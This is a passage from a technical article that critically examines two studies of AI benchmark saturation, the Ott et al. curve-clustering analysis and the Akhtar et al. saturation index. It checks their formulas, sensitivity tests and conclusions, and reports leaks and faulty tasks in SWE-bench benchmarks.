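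To see how common each pattern was, the team used a self-organizing map, a simple neural network that groups similar items. The map starts with a few randomly shaped prototype curves. In each of 50,000 rounds, it picks a real curve, finds the most similar prototype, and bends that prototype slightly towards the real curve. By the end, each prototype is roughly an average of the real curves nearest to it, and those curves form a group.

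The map sorted 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks. Some benchmarks have several curves because the team counted a dataset and task with several metrics as one benchmark. The steady-growth group had 460 curves (43%), the early-plateau group 378 (35%) and the late-burst group 241 (22%). The program was not given shapes to look for, but its user chooses the number of prototypes, so getting three groups is weak evidence that SOTA curves naturally come in three kinds.

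The map includes only curves with at least five records spread over at least a year. This rule left out 83% of the 3,765 benchmarks in the study. Many of those were hardly used, but the rule also excluded the benchmarks that saturated fastest. If the first model scores 85% and the second scores 99%, the benchmark is nearly solved after two records, too few for the map. The true share of early plateaus could be higher or lower than 35%.

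### Why a plateau at 70% looks like one at 99%

A gain of two points means something different on every metric. To put gains on a common scale, Ott and colleagues calculated the relative improvement of each record:

r = (current record − previous record) / (last record − first record)

Suppose one benchmark's successive records are 60%, 66%, 69% and 70%, and another's are 89%, 95%, 98% and 99%. Each benchmark gains ten points in total, so the three later records on each have relative improvements of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, although the first benchmark has 30 points of room left and the second has one.

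The grouping of curves has the same limitation, because the team rescaled each curve to run from 0 at its lowest value to 1 at its highest. A saturated benchmark and a stagnant one would have identical rescaled curves if their records arrived at the same pace. The 378 curves in the early-plateau group therefore mix saturated and stagnant benchmarks in unknown proportions.

Ott and colleagues worked this way because a metric's nominal limits are often misleading. On a test with two equally common answers, guessing gives 50%, so a score of 50% shows no skill. Wrong labels on some test items can put 100% out of reach for even a perfect model. The team would have preferred to use a trivially simple program's score as the lower limit and human experts' score as the upper limit, but few benchmarks have such figures. Human scores can also mislead, since models have beaten them on some language benchmarks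 by exploiting quirks in the data.

Normalizing by the recorded scores let the team compare thousands of benchmarks but removed the information needed to identify saturation. For metrics with a known maximum, such as accuracy, the team could have partly checked for saturation by counting how many of the early plateaus were above, say, 95%.

The formula can also create apparent bursts of progress. Relative improvements on a benchmark always add up to 1, so they average 0.5 on a benchmark with two gains and 0.1 on one with ten. Ott and colleagues found a slight cluster of large relative improvements in language around 2018 and 2019, and suggest that models were improving rapidly while benchmarks still had room for improvement. They may be right, but researchers also created many language benchmarks in those years, and a benchmark with few gains will have large relative improvements however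 fast models improve.

Vision benchmarks showed no simple pattern. The team concludes that progress on benchmarks is hard to predict, partly because a method from one field can suddenly help in another. For example, researchers applied convolutional networks to text after the networks had succeeded on images, and later adapted transformers from text to images.

The study's abstract overstates the evidence when it concludes that a "large fraction" of benchmarks "quickly trended towards near-saturation". About a third of the curves that met the entry rule had an early plateau, and some of those plateaus were probably well below the ceiling. "Quickly" is also doubtful because the curves were also scaled to the same length in time, so a plateau six months into a two-year curve looks the same as one three years into a twelve-year curve. Results missing from Papers with Code could distort the shapes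 further. The discussion section uses the more cautious term "stagnation/saturation", which the data do support.

### An index based on the top five scores

Akhtar and colleagues criticise the earlier study for not defining saturation quantitatively. They call a benchmark saturated if its top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and near its ceiling. If the scores are indistinguishable but not near the ceiling, they call the benchmark stagnated. Ott and colleagues use that term differently, for a benchmark on which models have stopped setting new records. Akhtar and colleagues add that saturation can be a good outcome if the benchmark is a valid test and the models have mastered the task.

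They selected 60 text-only benchmarks for language models, mainly from 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. A benchmark from these reports had to appear in at least five of them. The team added some benchmarks to fill gaps, such as multilingual ones, and excluded any without sufficiently recent scores. For each benchmark they calculated

saturation index = exp(−R²)

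where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models divided by the estimated error in that gap. The error arises because a test has a limited number of questions, and a model would score slightly differently on another set of the same kind. If the five models are tied, R is 0 and the index is 1. If the gap is twice the error, the index is only 0.02. The team classes a benchmark as highly saturated from 0.7 and very highly saturated from 0.9.

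Suppose the best model scores 92% and the fifth 90% on 1,000 questions. The usual formula for the error in the gap gives

√(0.92 × 0.08/1,000 + 0.90 × 0.10/1,000) = 0.0128

or about 1.3 points. R is then 0.02/0.0128 = 1.56 and the index is 0.09, which is low. By default, however, Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions with its square root, so 1,000 questions count as about 32. The error grows to 7.2 points, R shrinks to 0.28 and the index becomes 0.93, which is very high.

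They made this adjustment because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. With the full question counts, the largest benchmarks would have tiny errors and seldom appear saturated. A larger error is also reasonable because leaderboards differ in how they test models, which adds variation that the usual formula leaves out. But neither reason justifies the square root in particular. Because the models answer the same questions, their scores also tend to vary together, so the usual formula may already overstate the error in the gap.

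The choice makes a large difference to the five benchmarks the team presents as examples. The last column, which is not in the study, shows the index recalculated from the published figures using the full number of questions.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth (points) | Index, default | Index, full test size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench (mixed tasks, regularly updated) | 1,000 | 1.09 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
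| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming, regularly updated) | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.01 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.01 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.01 |

The team tested how its settings affected all 60 benchmarks. A rank correlation of 1 means two settings put the benchmarks in the same order. The last column gives the share of benchmarks that stayed in the same category, out of five ranging from very low to very high.

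| Comparison with the default | Rank correlation | Same category |
|---|---|---|
| Top three models instead of top five | 0.92 | 48.3% |
| Every benchmark treated as having one question | 0.88 | 23.3% |
| Full number of questions | 0.92 | 18.3% |

Akhtar and colleagues emphasise that the order of the benchmarks is stable and that most of those that changed category moved to a neighbouring one. This is good support for comparing benchmarks with one another but much weaker support for counting how many are saturated, because only 11 of the 60 kept their category when the team used the full number of questions.

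The index also leaves out the second half of the team's definition, closeness to the ceiling. It uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so the leading model always counts as having reached it. LiveBench has the highest index of the five examples even though its top models score only about 79%, and the team itself describes this as stagnation.

The formula tends to give higher index values to benchmarks that are far from solved, because the estimated error is largest for scores near 50%. On 1,000 questions with the default setting, scores of 99% and 97% give an index of 0.72, while scores of 51% and 49% give 0.98. Like the curve shapes from 2022, the index cannot distinguish saturation from stagnation.

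In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), other researchers apply it to coding, mathematics and question-answering benchmarks from the same collection and to seven writing benchmarks. However, writing scores often come from a judge's ratings, and Akhtar and colleagues warn that such scores need their own error estimates.

### Which benchmarks held up

With the default settings, 29 of the 60 benchmarks (48%) were highly or very highly saturated, 14 of them very highly. This share is not comparable with the 35% from 2022, which is the share of curves with an early plateau among both well-known and obscure language and vision benchmarks, whereas the 48% is the share of prominent language-model benchmarks with closely bunched scores. The 2026 figure may also already be out of date, because the leaderboards that the team gives as examples feature models from 2025, such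 as GPT-5 and Grok 4.

Of the benchmarks released in the previous 24 months, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than 60 months old, but the trend with age was not statistically significant. The data may understate the effect of age, because developers tend to stop reporting scores on benchmarks that no longer separate their models, and the team left out benchmarks without recent scores. The data come from a single point in time, so they don't show how fast each benchmark became saturated.

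In a regression on all the properties together, age and the number of questions had the most consistent links with saturation. The link with the number of questions is partly built into the index. If the scores in the earlier example stay at 92% and 90% but the test grows from 1,000 to 10,000 questions, the default index falls from 0.93 to 0.78. Larger tests do help to separate models, and the team recommends them, but the formula would give them a lower index in any case. The regression accounted for 88% of the variation in the index, but with so many properties and only 60 benchmarks, such a close fit may reflect overfitting.

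Age also complicates most comparisons between types of benchmark. Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also newer, with an average age of 33 months compared with 49. The 40 benchmarks with documented faults, such as wrong answers or leaked questions, were more saturated than the other 20, but were also about 21 months older. Citation counts had no significant link with saturation after adjusting for age. Saturation also differed little between benchmarks where models chose from a list of answers and those where they wrote their own.

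Expert curation is the most promising protection against saturation in the study. Benchmarks written or selected by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age, and some, including the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, remained unsaturated despite years of use. Akhtar and colleagues state in their abstract that expert curation affects how well a benchmark resists saturation. They write more cautiously in the main text that expert-driven design "may improve robustness" but that age still complicates the comparison, since the crowdsourced benchmarks were older overall. MATH-500, which has an index of 0.92, is expert-curated in their data.

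The evidence for regular updates is weaker. Ott and colleagues suggested "living benchmarks" that change over time. Akhtar and colleagues also recommend periodic updates, and they name Dynabench, which keeps collecting difficult new questions, and BIG-Bench, which has more than 200 parts, as designs that resist saturation. Neither is among the 60 benchmarks they studied, and they excluded BIG-Bench because it lacked suitable leaderboard data. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench are in the sample, and both had a high saturation index despite their updates.

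Keeping test questions or answers private should stop models from learning them in training. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and its conference abstract states that hiding test data "shows no protective effect". But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to tell whether hiding tests helps a great deal or not at all. If two of those four were saturated, for example, the 95% interval for the true share of private benchmarks that are saturated would run from 7% to 93%.

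Leaks can damage a benchmark. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software problems for models to fix, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every leading model tested could reproduce some of the human-written fixes or exact details of the problems. OpenAI also audited 138 problems that one of its models often failed and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, so it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels it "Flawed". OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but by July OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too.
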